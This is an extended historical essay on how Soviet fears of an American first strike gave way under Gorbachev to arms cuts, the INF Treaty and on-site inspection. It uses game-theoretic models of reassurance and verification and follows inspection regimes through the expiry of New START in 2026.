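Soviet officials had reasons to fear an American first strike. Two new American missiles, the MX and the Trident D-5, would be accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, and SDI might then stop the few that survived. From November 1983 the United States would also station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, minutes from Soviet territory. Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982, had run the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, and had made warning of a surprise attack its main task. The KGB and its allies started a project to watch for signs of such an attack, named RYaN from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

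From 7 to 11 November NATO ran Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. (Some accounts give 2 November as the start date, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) cites a US Air Force report that contradicts them.) Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later described a telegram from Moscow suggesting that the countdown to a first strike might have begun.

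Historians still disagree about how close this came to disaster. The best evidence of danger comes from Leonard Perroots, then in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe. In a 1989 memorandum republished by the National Security Archive (2025), Perroots reported that a Soviet air army had gone on alert and made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He had advised against raising the American alert in response, and later wondered what would have happened if he had recommended raising it. His memorandum led a presidential advisory board to investigate. Its 1990 report, which the National Security Archive (2015) obtained, concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger".

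Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, uses East German and Czechoslovak archives to argue the opposite. He finds that RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and that its staff did not settle their list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The East German military knew the outline of the exercise in advance, and an East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, whereas frightened commanders would probably have kept it in place. When the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, next met, on 15 November, it discussed domestic matters.

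These two accounts are mostly about different people. Perroots was describing air units in central Europe, while Miles is strongest on the leadership. It is likely that some units prepared for nuclear war but that the Politburo never considered starting one. This combination would still have been dangerous, because each side's precautions could have alarmed the other. The KGB's archives remain closed, and the State Department has removed Perroots's memorandum from its official history, so the argument will probably continue.

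### Reagan concludes that the fear is real

On 18 November 1983 Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that his government ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. In his memoirs he recalled realising that many Soviet officials saw Americans as "potential aggressors who might hurl nuclear weapons at them in a first strike". But his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled that Reagan thought the Soviets were either irrationally afraid or pretending to be, and that he should ignore them either way.

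Reagan's diary is better evidence than McFarlane's account, because Reagan wrote the entry that week and McFarlane's account dates from 1988. But in the same entry, Reagan asked what the Soviets had that anyone would want. He understood that they were afraid, though not yet that his own weapons gave them reason to be. In another note, quoted by the National Security Archive, he wrote "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat" and said he wanted to explore this face to face.

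Reagan was also learning that the Soviet build-up was smaller than his officials had claimed. In September 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet weapons purchases had been almost flat since 1976, according to *Bringing Down the Walls* (Savranskaya, 2014), which draws on both governments' records.

In January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about an imaginary Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, who would have a lot in common with an American one. Soviet leaders hardly noticed it. Andropov died the next month, and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, was also ill. In April Reagan added a handwritten postscript to a letter to Chernenko, acknowledging the Soviet people's terrible losses in past wars and denying any offensive intentions. Soviet leaders had heard such assurances alongside a large American arms build-up, and they usually responded to whatever was most hostile.

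### What Gorbachev came to believe

Mikhail Gorbachev succeeded Chernenko in March 1985 and at first viewed SDI much as his predecessors had. In June he wrote to Reagan that it would lead to space weapons "capable of performing purely offensive missions". Reagan thought Gorbachev "totally dedicated to traditional Soviet goals".

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985. They reached no arms agreement, but jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and that neither side would seek military superiority. Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official who soon became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, wrote in his diary that the arms race was continuing as before but that he could see a turning point.

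On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Western governments dismissed this as propaganda. Three days after the proposal, Chernyaev, who later worked for Gorbachev, wrote that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race no matter what, because "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". This is Chernyaev's interpretation, but it fits what Gorbachev did next. If it is right, Gorbachev had been in office for less than a year and had met Reagan only once when he stopped expecting an attack.

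The new military doctrine of "reasonable sufficiency" followed from this belief. The Soviet Union would keep enough forces to deter or repel an attack but would no longer match every Western weapon. Soviet commanders had long held that failing to match a NATO build-up would admit weakness. According to the Center for History and New Media, an American university project that publishes translated Soviet documents, Gorbachev told the Politburo in May 1987 that the West wanted the Soviet Union to keep matching it because this would exhaust the Soviet economy. In Richardson's equations, reasonable sufficiency lowers the reaction term, k.

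Gorbachev's fear of SDI took longer to fade. In March 1986 he asked the Politburo, "Maybe we should stop being afraid of SDI?" Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, two leading Soviet scientists, had been telling him that it would not work. But he kept demanding limits on it for almost a year.

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Ukraine. Gorbachev took the disaster as a small sample of what even a limited nuclear war would do to Europe. Soon afterwards he ordered his negotiators at a conference in Stockholm to accept foreign inspection of military activities. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) recounts that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, repeatedly accused the chief negotiator of "state treason".

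Gorbachev also worried about the cost of the arms race. On 8 October 1986 he told the Politburo that it was "overloading our economy", and that "if they force a second arms race on us, we will be finished", according to *Der Spiegel*'s text as quoted by National Review. He no longer expected the Americans to attack, but he thought they might bankrupt the Soviet Union.

### Two days in Reykjavik

Gorbachev and Reagan met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. The Soviet delegation proposed halving long-range weapons, removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe and eventually abolishing all nuclear weapons. In return, the United States would confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan accepted the idea of abolition but insisted on testing SDI, and repeatedly offered to share it once it worked. Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share milking machines.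 Reagan then asked him to allow testing as a personal favour. Gorbachev refused, and they went home without an agreement.

Gorbachev had good reason to object, because even a modest defence could be decisive if both sides had disarmed and the side with the defence had hidden a few missiles. Reagan saw SDI as insurance against the same kind of cheating, but this made sense only if both countries had SDI. During the night, Georgi Arbatov, a Soviet expert on the United States, told the American negotiator Paul Nitze that accepting the offer "would require an exceptional level of trust".

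Even so, Gorbachev came home thinking better of Reagan. Chernyaev recorded that Gorbachev "never again spoke about Reagan in his inner circle as he had before". Gorbachev now thought Reagan was sincere about abolishing nuclear weapons, but believed that hawks in Washington still wanted nuclear superiority. Margaret Thatcher flew to Washington to object to abolition, and American officials began playing down what Reagan had said. On 30 October Gorbachev told the Politburo that he would now accept SDI tests in the air and at ground sites, though not in space. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, took this concession to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, in Vienna, but the Americans would not discuss it.

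### Gorbachev unties the package

The Soviet Union had insisted that any agreement on missiles include limits on SDI. On 26 February 1987 the Politburo considered dropping this link for intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev still sounded distrustful of the Americans. In notes published by the National Security Archive, he complains about putting up with "all the American insolence". Andrei Gromyko, who had been foreign minister for 28 years and was no dove, suggested taking the SS-20, the main Soviet intermediate-range missile, out of the package. He called this a step backwards, but said conditions had changed. Gorbachev announced the new position two days later.

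In April Gorbachev told Shultz that he would also give up the Oka, a new shorter-range missile that the Soviet military considered exempt because its stated range was 400 kilometres. He had not consulted the Politburo or the military, and he did not tell the Politburo until July. On 8 December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each side send inspectors to check. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

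Wheeler and colleagues argue that Gorbachev could not have done this without trusting Reagan. They distinguish trust in a partner's intentions from trust in his ability to deliver, and they grant that Gorbachev doubted Reagan's ability. Reagan had lost his Senate majority and was in trouble over secret arms sales to Iran. The records support a rather limited trust. In his memoirs Gorbachev called the April meeting with Shultz a "milestone", but at the time he told the Politburo that Shultz had brought nothing new and was too close to the arms industry. He seems to have trusted Reagan not to exploit Soviet concessions, without expecting much in return for them.

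The United States met that lower standard. Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, later said that the administration had agreed not to try to overthrow the Soviet system, not to let other disputes stop arms talks, and not to gloat when Moscow made concessions.

Gorbachev then turned to the forces that most worried Western Europe. On 7 December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. He asked for nothing in exchange. The same day, a CIA analyst told senators that people would have called him crazy if he had predicted such a cut. Reagan, who met Gorbachev an hour after the speech, said only that "it all sounded good to him", and President-elect George Bush did not mention it.

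### Why the cuts persuaded people

Reagan had been assuring Soviet leaders since 1984 that he meant no harm, and Soviet leaders had always called their own intentions peaceful. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, explains why such assurances achieve little and what works better. In his model, a state is trustworthy if it would rather cooperate than exploit a cooperative rival, but its rival cannot tell whether it is trustworthy. A trustworthy state can prove itself by taking a risk, if it is more willing than an untrustworthy one to take risks for cooperation.

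Suppose a state is considering a military cut and sees an even chance that its rival will respond in kind. A state that wants only security values the resulting cooperation at 10. An aggressive state values it at 2 because it would have to give up its hopes of conquest. The table shows the average payoff, which is half the gain from cooperation minus half the loss if the rival doesn't respond in kind.

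| Loss if the rival exploits the cut | Payoff to a security-seeking state | Payoff to an aggressive state | Who makes the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.5 | +0.5 | Both |
| 6 | +2 | −2 | Only the security-seeking state |
| 12 | −1 | −5 | Neither |

A small arms cut reveals nothing about a state's intentions, because an aggressive state would make it too. A very large cut is too dangerous for any state. But a security-seeking state would make some cuts in between that an aggressive state would not.

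Real signals are less clear-cut, so an observer has to work with probabilities. Suppose American officials give a 0.2 chance that the Soviet Union only wants security. They think such a state would make a lopsided cut with probability 0.8, and an aggressive one with probability 0.1. If the Soviet Union makes the cut, Bayes' rule gives their new belief:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 0.67

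A second, independent cut of the same strength raises it again:

(0.67 × 0.8) / (0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.1) = 0.94

Each cut multiplies the odds that a state is security-seeking by eight, because a security-seeking state is eight times as likely as an aggressive one to make it. Peaceful words are much weaker evidence, since an aggressive state loses nothing by using them and may gain if its rival relaxes. If security-seeking states promise peace with probability 0.95 and aggressive ones with probability 0.9, a promise raises the rival's belief that the state is security-seeking from 0.2 to only 0.21.

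Observers who begin with less trust need more evidence:

| Belief at the start | After one cut | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

This may be why American officials changed their views at such different speeds. In Moscow in May 1988, Reagan said that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. But in January 1989 Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said publicly that the Cold War was not over, and the new administration spent months reviewing its policy. Wheeler and colleagues describe some of the hardliners in Reagan's first term as treating even Soviet compliance with treaties as camouflage. Arms cuts could never have changed these hardliners' minds, because a cut is not evidence of peaceful intentions if an aggressive state is just as likely to make it as a peaceful one.

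This calculation also assumes that the cuts are independent. Sceptics suspected that Gorbachev wanted a pause to repair the economy before resuming the competition. An aggressive state with that plan would probably make the second cut if it had made the first. If the chance of this were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the second cut would raise the belief that the state is not aggressive from 0.67 to only 0.76.

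Some Soviet steps were therefore better signals than others. The INF Treaty was lopsided, but it also removed the Pershing IIs that Soviet commanders feared and left the Soviet Union with about 10,000 long-range warheads, so even an aggressive Soviet Union might have signed it. An aggressive Soviet Union would have been much less likely to pull tank divisions out of central Europe, leave Afghanistan in February 1989, or stand aside that autumn as its allied governments in Eastern Europe fell. Any plan to invade Western Europe depended on those countries. Gorbachev was also visibly risking his own position, and American officials believe a signal when the leader who sends it does that, according to *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021).

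Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and the results broadly supported it, but players risking small sums are in a very different position from governments risking invasion. The model fits the change in American views better than the change in Gorbachev's. The Americans became convinced after the Soviets made real sacrifices, but Gorbachev changed his mind about Reagan mainly after conversations, when the Americans had given up almost nothing. Perhaps Reagan's support for abolishing nuclear weapons was a greater political risk than ordinary talk, since it put him at odds with his allies and his own officials.

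Nuclear weapons are probably the larger part of the answer. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads that would survive a first strike, so it could still retaliate if Gorbachev was wrong about Reagan. Wheeler and colleagues object that Soviet generals did not feel safe, which is true of many of them. But Gorbachev did not weigh the nuclear balance as they did. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, describes him as morally revolted by nuclear weapons and having little interest in the details of the strategic balance.

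Once American leaders were convinced, they began to take risks too. In July 1991 Bush and Gorbachev signed START, which limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under the treaty's counting rules. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships, without waiting for a treaty. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The Soviet Union broke up that December.

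### American pressure and Soviet decline

Many Americans credit Reagan's military build-up with the de-escalation, and pressure did help in some cases. At the Politburo meeting of 8 October 1986, Gromyko called the deployment of the SS-20 "a major error", and it is hard to imagine him saying so if NATO had not deployed its own missiles in response. Gorbachev also feared a second arms race partly because of American spending.

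The timing does not fit this explanation well, however. When American pressure was greatest, in 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks and stayed away for over a year. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that the hard line nearly always had the opposite of its intended effect on the Politburo, because it persuaded Soviet leaders that American hostility was permanent. Dobrynin had an interest in saying that diplomacy would have worked better, but the walkout supports his account. Gorbachev also made his largest concessions after he had mostly stopped fearing SDI, supposedly the strongest source of pressure.

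The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth have made the strongest case that economic decline explains the change in Soviet thinking. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, while military spending took perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of output, compared with about 6 per cent in the United States. The Soviet Union was also cut off from the international supply chains that were making Western firms more productive. In their view, the new ideas in Moscow were largely a response to these problems, and officials who disliked the ideas had no better plan. Gromyko's suggestion about the SS-20 supports this view, because an old-guard leader reached one of Gorbachev's most important concessions for practical reasons.

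But the CIA figures suggest that economic decline without a change of belief only slowed the Soviet build-up. Weapons purchases stayed almost flat from 1976 to 1983 under leaders who still feared and distrusted the United States, and those leaders did not make lopsided cuts or admit inspectors. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that a weak economy made Gorbachev's policy possible but did not dictate it. Chernyaev, who saw Gorbachev almost daily, agreed that economic pressure did not fully explain his motives.

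### Experts, leaders and the other candidates

Robert English and Matthew Evangelista put more weight on where the ideas came from. English, a historian of Soviet thought, traces them to reform-minded intellectuals who had decided long before 1985 that their country should join the West instead of confronting it. Evangelista, a political scientist, studies the Soviet scientists and doctors who met their Western counterparts at meetings such as the Pugwash conferences and brought arguments back. The National Security Archive describes the party's International Department, where Chernyaev worked, as an oasis of enlightened thinking.

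Experts changed the content of Soviet policy. Velikhov and Sagdeev gave Gorbachev a technical reason to stop worrying about SDI. The idea of "common security", that neither side could be safe unless both were, came partly from an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme. But many of the same experts had given advice under Leonid Brezhnev with much less effect, because they needed a leader who wanted to hear it.

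So the explanations depend a good deal on what a different general secretary would have done. Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov were Gorbachev's closest rivals in 1985. English thinks either would probably have continued the confrontation, and the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and George Breslauer find it hard to imagine Grishin de-escalating as Gorbachev did. They are probably right, but such forecasts are uncertain. Judging Grishin by his record means relying on the kind of evidence that misled analysts about Gorbachev. In November 1985, American intelligence predicted that Gorbachev's domestic measures would be "activist but essentially conservative".

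A more cautious leader than Gorbachev would probably have held military spending down, as the Politburo had since 1976, and might have made a deal on intermediate-range missiles once Gromyko was willing to consider it. Such a leader seems much less likely to have given up the Oka missile without asking his generals, cut half a million troops without concessions in return, or let Poland and East Germany leave Soviet control. Those acts did the most to change American minds, so without Gorbachev the arms race might well have slowed, but the rivalry would probably have outlasted the 1980s.

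Reagan mattered less than Gorbachev but more than an average president would have. Frank Carlucci, who became his national security adviser after Reykjavik, thought abolishing nuclear weapons was dangerous, and few other presidents would have raised the idea. Reagan's anti-communist record also made it hard to accuse him of weakness, and the Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, argues that a shift in power alone cannot explain the growth of trust in these years. That seems right, although power set limits on that growth. Suri (2002), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, likewise holds that the change required both personal will and favourable circumstances. Lebow (1999), in *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective*, warns against looking only at Gorbachev, because the conflict had already changed a great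 deal before 1985. The agreements of 1972 are an example of that earlier change.

### What reassurance cost

Gorbachev gave up more missiles than the Americans in 1987, got no limit on SDI beyond the ABM Treaty, and withdrew from Eastern Europe without a written promise about its future. On 9 February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, told him that NATO would move "not one inch eastward". The National Security Archive's *NATO Expansion* (2017) documents similar assurances from Western leaders in 1990 and 1991. None of them appeared in a treaty as a limit on NATO's membership, and the alliance admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. Gorbachev said in 2014 that nobody had discussed expansion into Eastern Europe at the time, but he called the later expansion a violation of the spirit of those assurances.

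Many Russians remember these years as a time when their country made concessions and its rivals took advantage. Vladimir Putin has repeatedly cited the broken assurances about NATO, and has described the INF Treaty as one-sided disarmament because it did not cover American sea- and air-launched missiles. But the arms cuts did not break up the Soviet Union, which fell mainly because of a collapsing economy, nationalism in its republics and Gorbachev's political reforms. Moscow also kept a nuclear arsenal large enough to deter anyone. Gorbachev had presented disarmament and reform as one programme, however, so it isn't surprising that his critics reject them together.

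Chinese leaders have studied the Soviet collapse, and their main lessons are about party control. In a speech in late 2012 that later leaked, Xi Jinping, the new head of the Chinese Communist Party, blamed the collapse on wavering beliefs and the party's loss of control over the army, and complained that nobody had been man enough to resist. He was not talking about missile treaties, but a leader who sees Gorbachev as the man who lost his country is unlikely to copy his methods. Gorbachev's fate has made it harder to ask a leader in Moscow or Beijing to take similar risks to show good faith.

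## On-site inspection begins, spreads and lapses, 1986–2026

In 1986, eighteen months after taking office, Gorbachev accepted foreign inspection, which Soviet leaders had resisted for thirty years. The superpowers badly needed inspectors by then, because satellites could count silos but could not reliably track the SS-20, a truck-mounted missile that its crew could move at night and park under a roof. A ban on such missiles was hard to imagine without on-site inspection. Inspections continued for more than thirty years before stopping in 2020, and the last treaty that provided for them expired in February 2026.

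### Marshal Akhromeyev goes to Stockholm

The Soviet Union first accepted on-site inspection for troop exercises. At a conference that opened in Stockholm in January 1984, 35 states negotiated measures to make a surprise attack in Europe harder to prepare. NATO countries wanted advance notice of large exercises and a right to inspect them, while the Soviet Union preferred general declarations.

The Politburo argued in August 1986 about whether to accept on-site inspection. Oleg Grinevsky, the chief Soviet negotiator, said inspection would also let Soviet officers learn about American forces. Marshal Akhromeyev objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were, and "see all that shame". The politicians outvoted him. At the end of the month he had to announce the concession in Stockholm himself, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tough Security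 Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*.

Khrushchev had also refused inspectors because they would have found the Soviet Union weak. But according to the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Gorbachev and his allies had come to think that the generals were mostly protecting themselves. Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later called the military's resistance "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Inspections would embarrass Soviet commanders but give NATO little it could use, and they might help Gorbachev monitor his own armed forces.

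Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, credits Soviet acceptance of on-site inspection to Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Grinevsky, who together overcame the opposition of the KGB and the military. He finds that the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, which had shown how dangerous Soviet secrecy could be, was not decisive.

The agreement let any state that doubted another's compliance demand an inspection, and the other could not refuse. Up to four inspectors could enter the country within 36 hours of the request. They had 48 hours to inspect from the ground or the air, with their own maps, cameras and binoculars. The text, which appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, did not require a country to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country, and let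 it keep inspectors out of sensitive installations. States carried out only five inspections in 1987, so trying out the idea placed little burden on the Soviet military.

### Washington has second thoughts

In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States had asked for "anytime, anywhere" inspections, meaning almost unrestricted access to any site connected with missiles. American officials had sometimes made such proposals insincerely during the Cold War, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse, which would give them the moral high ground.

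Once Moscow began to agree to on-site inspection, American agencies had to consider what Soviet inspectors might learn in American factories about stealth technology, radar or manufacturing methods. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspection at all. Critics nicknamed the American position the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant. By 1987 the two governments had partly switched positions. According to Coe and Vaynman, Yuli Vorontsov, who led the Soviet delegation, pointed out that the Americans wanted to send inspectors only to the factory gates, while he was offering to let them inside.

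The final treaty limited inspections to sites that the two governments had listed, so inspectors had no right to search a forest or an unlisted warehouse for hidden missiles. The total ban partly made up for this limit, much as the building holiday had done for battleships. After 1991, a single SS-20 anywhere would be a violation, and any training or missile tests by a hidden force would carry some risk of detection by satellite.

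### Inside the INF Treaty

The two governments first exchanged data on how many missiles and launchers they had and where they kept them, which gave inspectors specific claims to check.

The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988. For sixty days from 1 July, teams of up to ten people made "baseline" inspections to check the lists against what was on the ground. American inspectors could visit 130 Soviet sites, some of them in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet inspectors could visit 31 American sites in Western Europe and the United States. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections*, a team gave sixteen hours' notice before arriving in the country but named the site only after landing. By the end of August the Americans had covered every site on their list except the missile plant at Votkinsk, where they had posted permanent inspectors.

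Both governments worried about spies. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Harahan's official history of the American inspection agency, records that the head of the FBI chose one of the agency's first three deputy directors. Staff also rehearsed what to do if a Soviet inspector asked to defect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Moscow Summit*.

Inspectors then watched the missiles being destroyed. Soviet crews blew up most of theirs, and American crews burned out the rocket motors of the Pershings on fixed stands. The Soviet total was more than twice the American one:

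| Missiles | Number destroyed |
|---|---|
| Soviet SS-12 | 718 |
| Soviet SS-20 | 654 |
| Soviet SS-23 (Oka) | 239 |
| Soviet SS-4 | 149 |
| Soviet SSC-X-4 cruise missile | 80 |
| Soviet SS-5 | 6 |
| **All Soviet** | **1,846** |
| **All American (Pershings and cruise missiles)** | **846** |

The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 missiles in May 1991. The treaty allowed both countries to remove the nuclear warheads before destroying the missiles, and to reuse them.

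Until 2001, each side could also inspect listed sites at short notice to check that missiles had not returned. The limit was twenty inspections a year at first and ten by the end. In the first three years, American inspectors made more than 400 visits of all kinds and Soviet inspectors more than 230, according to figures from the agency's history reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

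The hardest problem was at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow. The plant there had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. American inspectors had to detect this 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister without learning how the SS-25 worked.

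Up to thirty inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its gates day and night, but they could not go in. They planned to measure the missile inside each railcar with an X-ray machine called CargoScan. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister of their choice opened. According to The Moscow Times (2015), CargoScan was still not working after the first year, and Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, used the delay to argue that nobody could verify it. Later the Soviet side complained that the images showed several centimetres more of the missile than the two governments had agreed.

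In return, Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Between 400 and 500 vehicles came and went each week. If one was large enough to carry a Pershing stage, the inspectors checked its cargo with a tape measure and a fixed rod.

### Counting the warheads on a missile

START, which Bush and Gorbachev signed in 1991, extended these methods to long-range weapons. It assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, so a missile assigned ten counted as ten even if it carried four. Inspectors could look at the front of a missile to confirm that it carried no more than its assigned number. American inspectors also stayed at Votkinsk until START expired in December 2009.

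New START, which replaced it in 2011, counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, with each bomber counting as one warhead, and to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, and each could make eighteen inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. After arriving at a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and compared the number of warheads on it with the number the host had just declared. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

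If a quarter of a country's missiles carried extra warheads, checking ten missiles at random each year would have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only one missile in a hundred did, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. Inspections could therefore deter large-scale cheating but would probably miss a small amount. With 1,550 warheads on each side, a few extra would have made almost no military difference.

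### Why deals with inspectors are rare

Coe and Vaynman point out that two rivals that match each other's weapons spend a great deal and end up about where they began, so both would gain by agreeing not to. A government can always calm its rival's fear of cheating by allowing inspections, but the inspections would also show the rival other things. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why such agreements are rare.

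In their model, a deal has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough that a state would not gain by cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it learns in a war or an arms race than keep the deal (the security requirement).

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two can conflict. Suppose a state would gain 6 by arming in secret and lose 4 if its rival caught it. It can expect to lose by cheating once the chance of detection passes 60 per cent, since 0.4 × 6 equals 0.6 × 4. Suppose also that the inspecting state values keeping the deal at 2 and will break it if the secrets it learns are worth more.

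| Access | Chance of catching cheating | Value of secrets learned at a plant with few secrets | Value of secrets learned at a plant with many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Inspectors at the gate | 70% | 1 | 3 |
| Inspectors anywhere | 95% | 4 | 9 |

Inspectors at the gate make a deal possible at the plant with few secrets. Neither satellites nor inspectors make one possible at the other plant, because satellites miss too much and inspectors would learn too many of its secrets. The two states will keep arming there, even though both would be better off if they stopped.

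The INF Treaty is Coe and Vaynman's main example of an arms agreement that relied on inspectors. Satellites could not follow mobile missiles, and "anytime, anywhere" inspections would have exposed too much on both sides. Inspectors at one factory gate, with a machine that measured little more than the length of a rocket stage, provided enough monitoring without exposing too much.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their example of an impossible deal. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and by 1996 he had suspended the programmes. But his palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons also ran his bodyguard. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings,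 Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that the inspectors posed to the regime. Iraq obstructed the inspectors at the palaces and security sites, most American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Democracies have had the same worry. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces, partly because France would have learned how few weapons Britain had. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". In 1991 the United States opposed stronger monitoring of the ban on biological weapons, mainly to protect its biodefence work, even though it had discovered an enormous Soviet weapons programme.

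The trade-off between transparency and security cannot explain every failure to reach a deal. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring gave away no other secrets, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Their proof assumes that the rivals can divide what they are disputing in a way that both prefer to racing. In 1912 Britain and Germany could count each other's battleships without inspectors, but they failed to reach a deal because they could not agree on what Britain would do in a continental war.

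The trade-off also depends on what governments believe. Soviet missile plants held much the same kinds of secrets in 1987 as in 1983. The Americans had narrowed their proposal, which helped, but Gorbachev had also stopped expecting an attack, so the secrets seemed less worth protecting. A leader who feared invasion would have considered the same inspections dangerous. This makes the theory harder to test, because often the best evidence of how dangerous a government considered inspection is whether it agreed to it.

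### Inspection and trust

Gorbachev accepted inspectors in August 1986, two months before the Reykjavik summit improved his opinion of Reagan. In February 1987 he was still complaining about American insolence. He had become less afraid of the United States, but he did not yet trust it much. A change of leader may have mattered more. According to the New Books Network's summary, Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that the uncertainty that follows domestic political change can make arms control possible.

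Inspection created trust among the people who carried it out. George Connell, one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk, told a reporter at the time that he was "paid to be skeptical". Decades later he said he greatly respected the Soviet rocket officers he had worked with. The Moscow Times (2012) reports that the postings even led to marriages. But these were a few hundred people, many of whom had built careers on making the treaty work.

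There is less evidence that inspection made the two governments trust each other's intentions. American and Russian teams kept inspecting each other's bases for six years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, while relations worsened. The inspections gave each government good reason to believe the other's warhead count, which is useful even between enemies, but they could not show what either planned to do in Ukraine.

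### The limits lapse

The INF Treaty had no end date, but its inspections stopped in 2001. From at least 2013, the United States complained that Russia was violating the treaty, and it later identified the weapon as the 9M729 cruise missile. Russia denied that the missile could fly more than 500 kilometres, and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. With no inspections to invoke, the two governments argued for years without settling either charge. Inspections might not have settled the main charge, about the 9M729's range, because inspectors cannot easily tell how far a missile flies by measuring it. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

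The COVID-19 pandemic halted New START inspections in 2020, and the two countries never restarted them. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia could not admit Americans to its nuclear sites while the United States and NATO were openly seeking its defeat, The Republic reports. His stated reason is an almost pure example of the security requirement. Russia also hoped the suspension would discourage American aid to Ukraine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*.

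Russia promised to keep to the treaty's limits and seems to have mostly done so, but American officials could no longer be sure. In their 2024 compliance report, they judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*).

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump first said this sounded like a good idea but later rejected it. His administration wanted a new agreement that included China, whose arsenal was much smaller but growing fast. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking.

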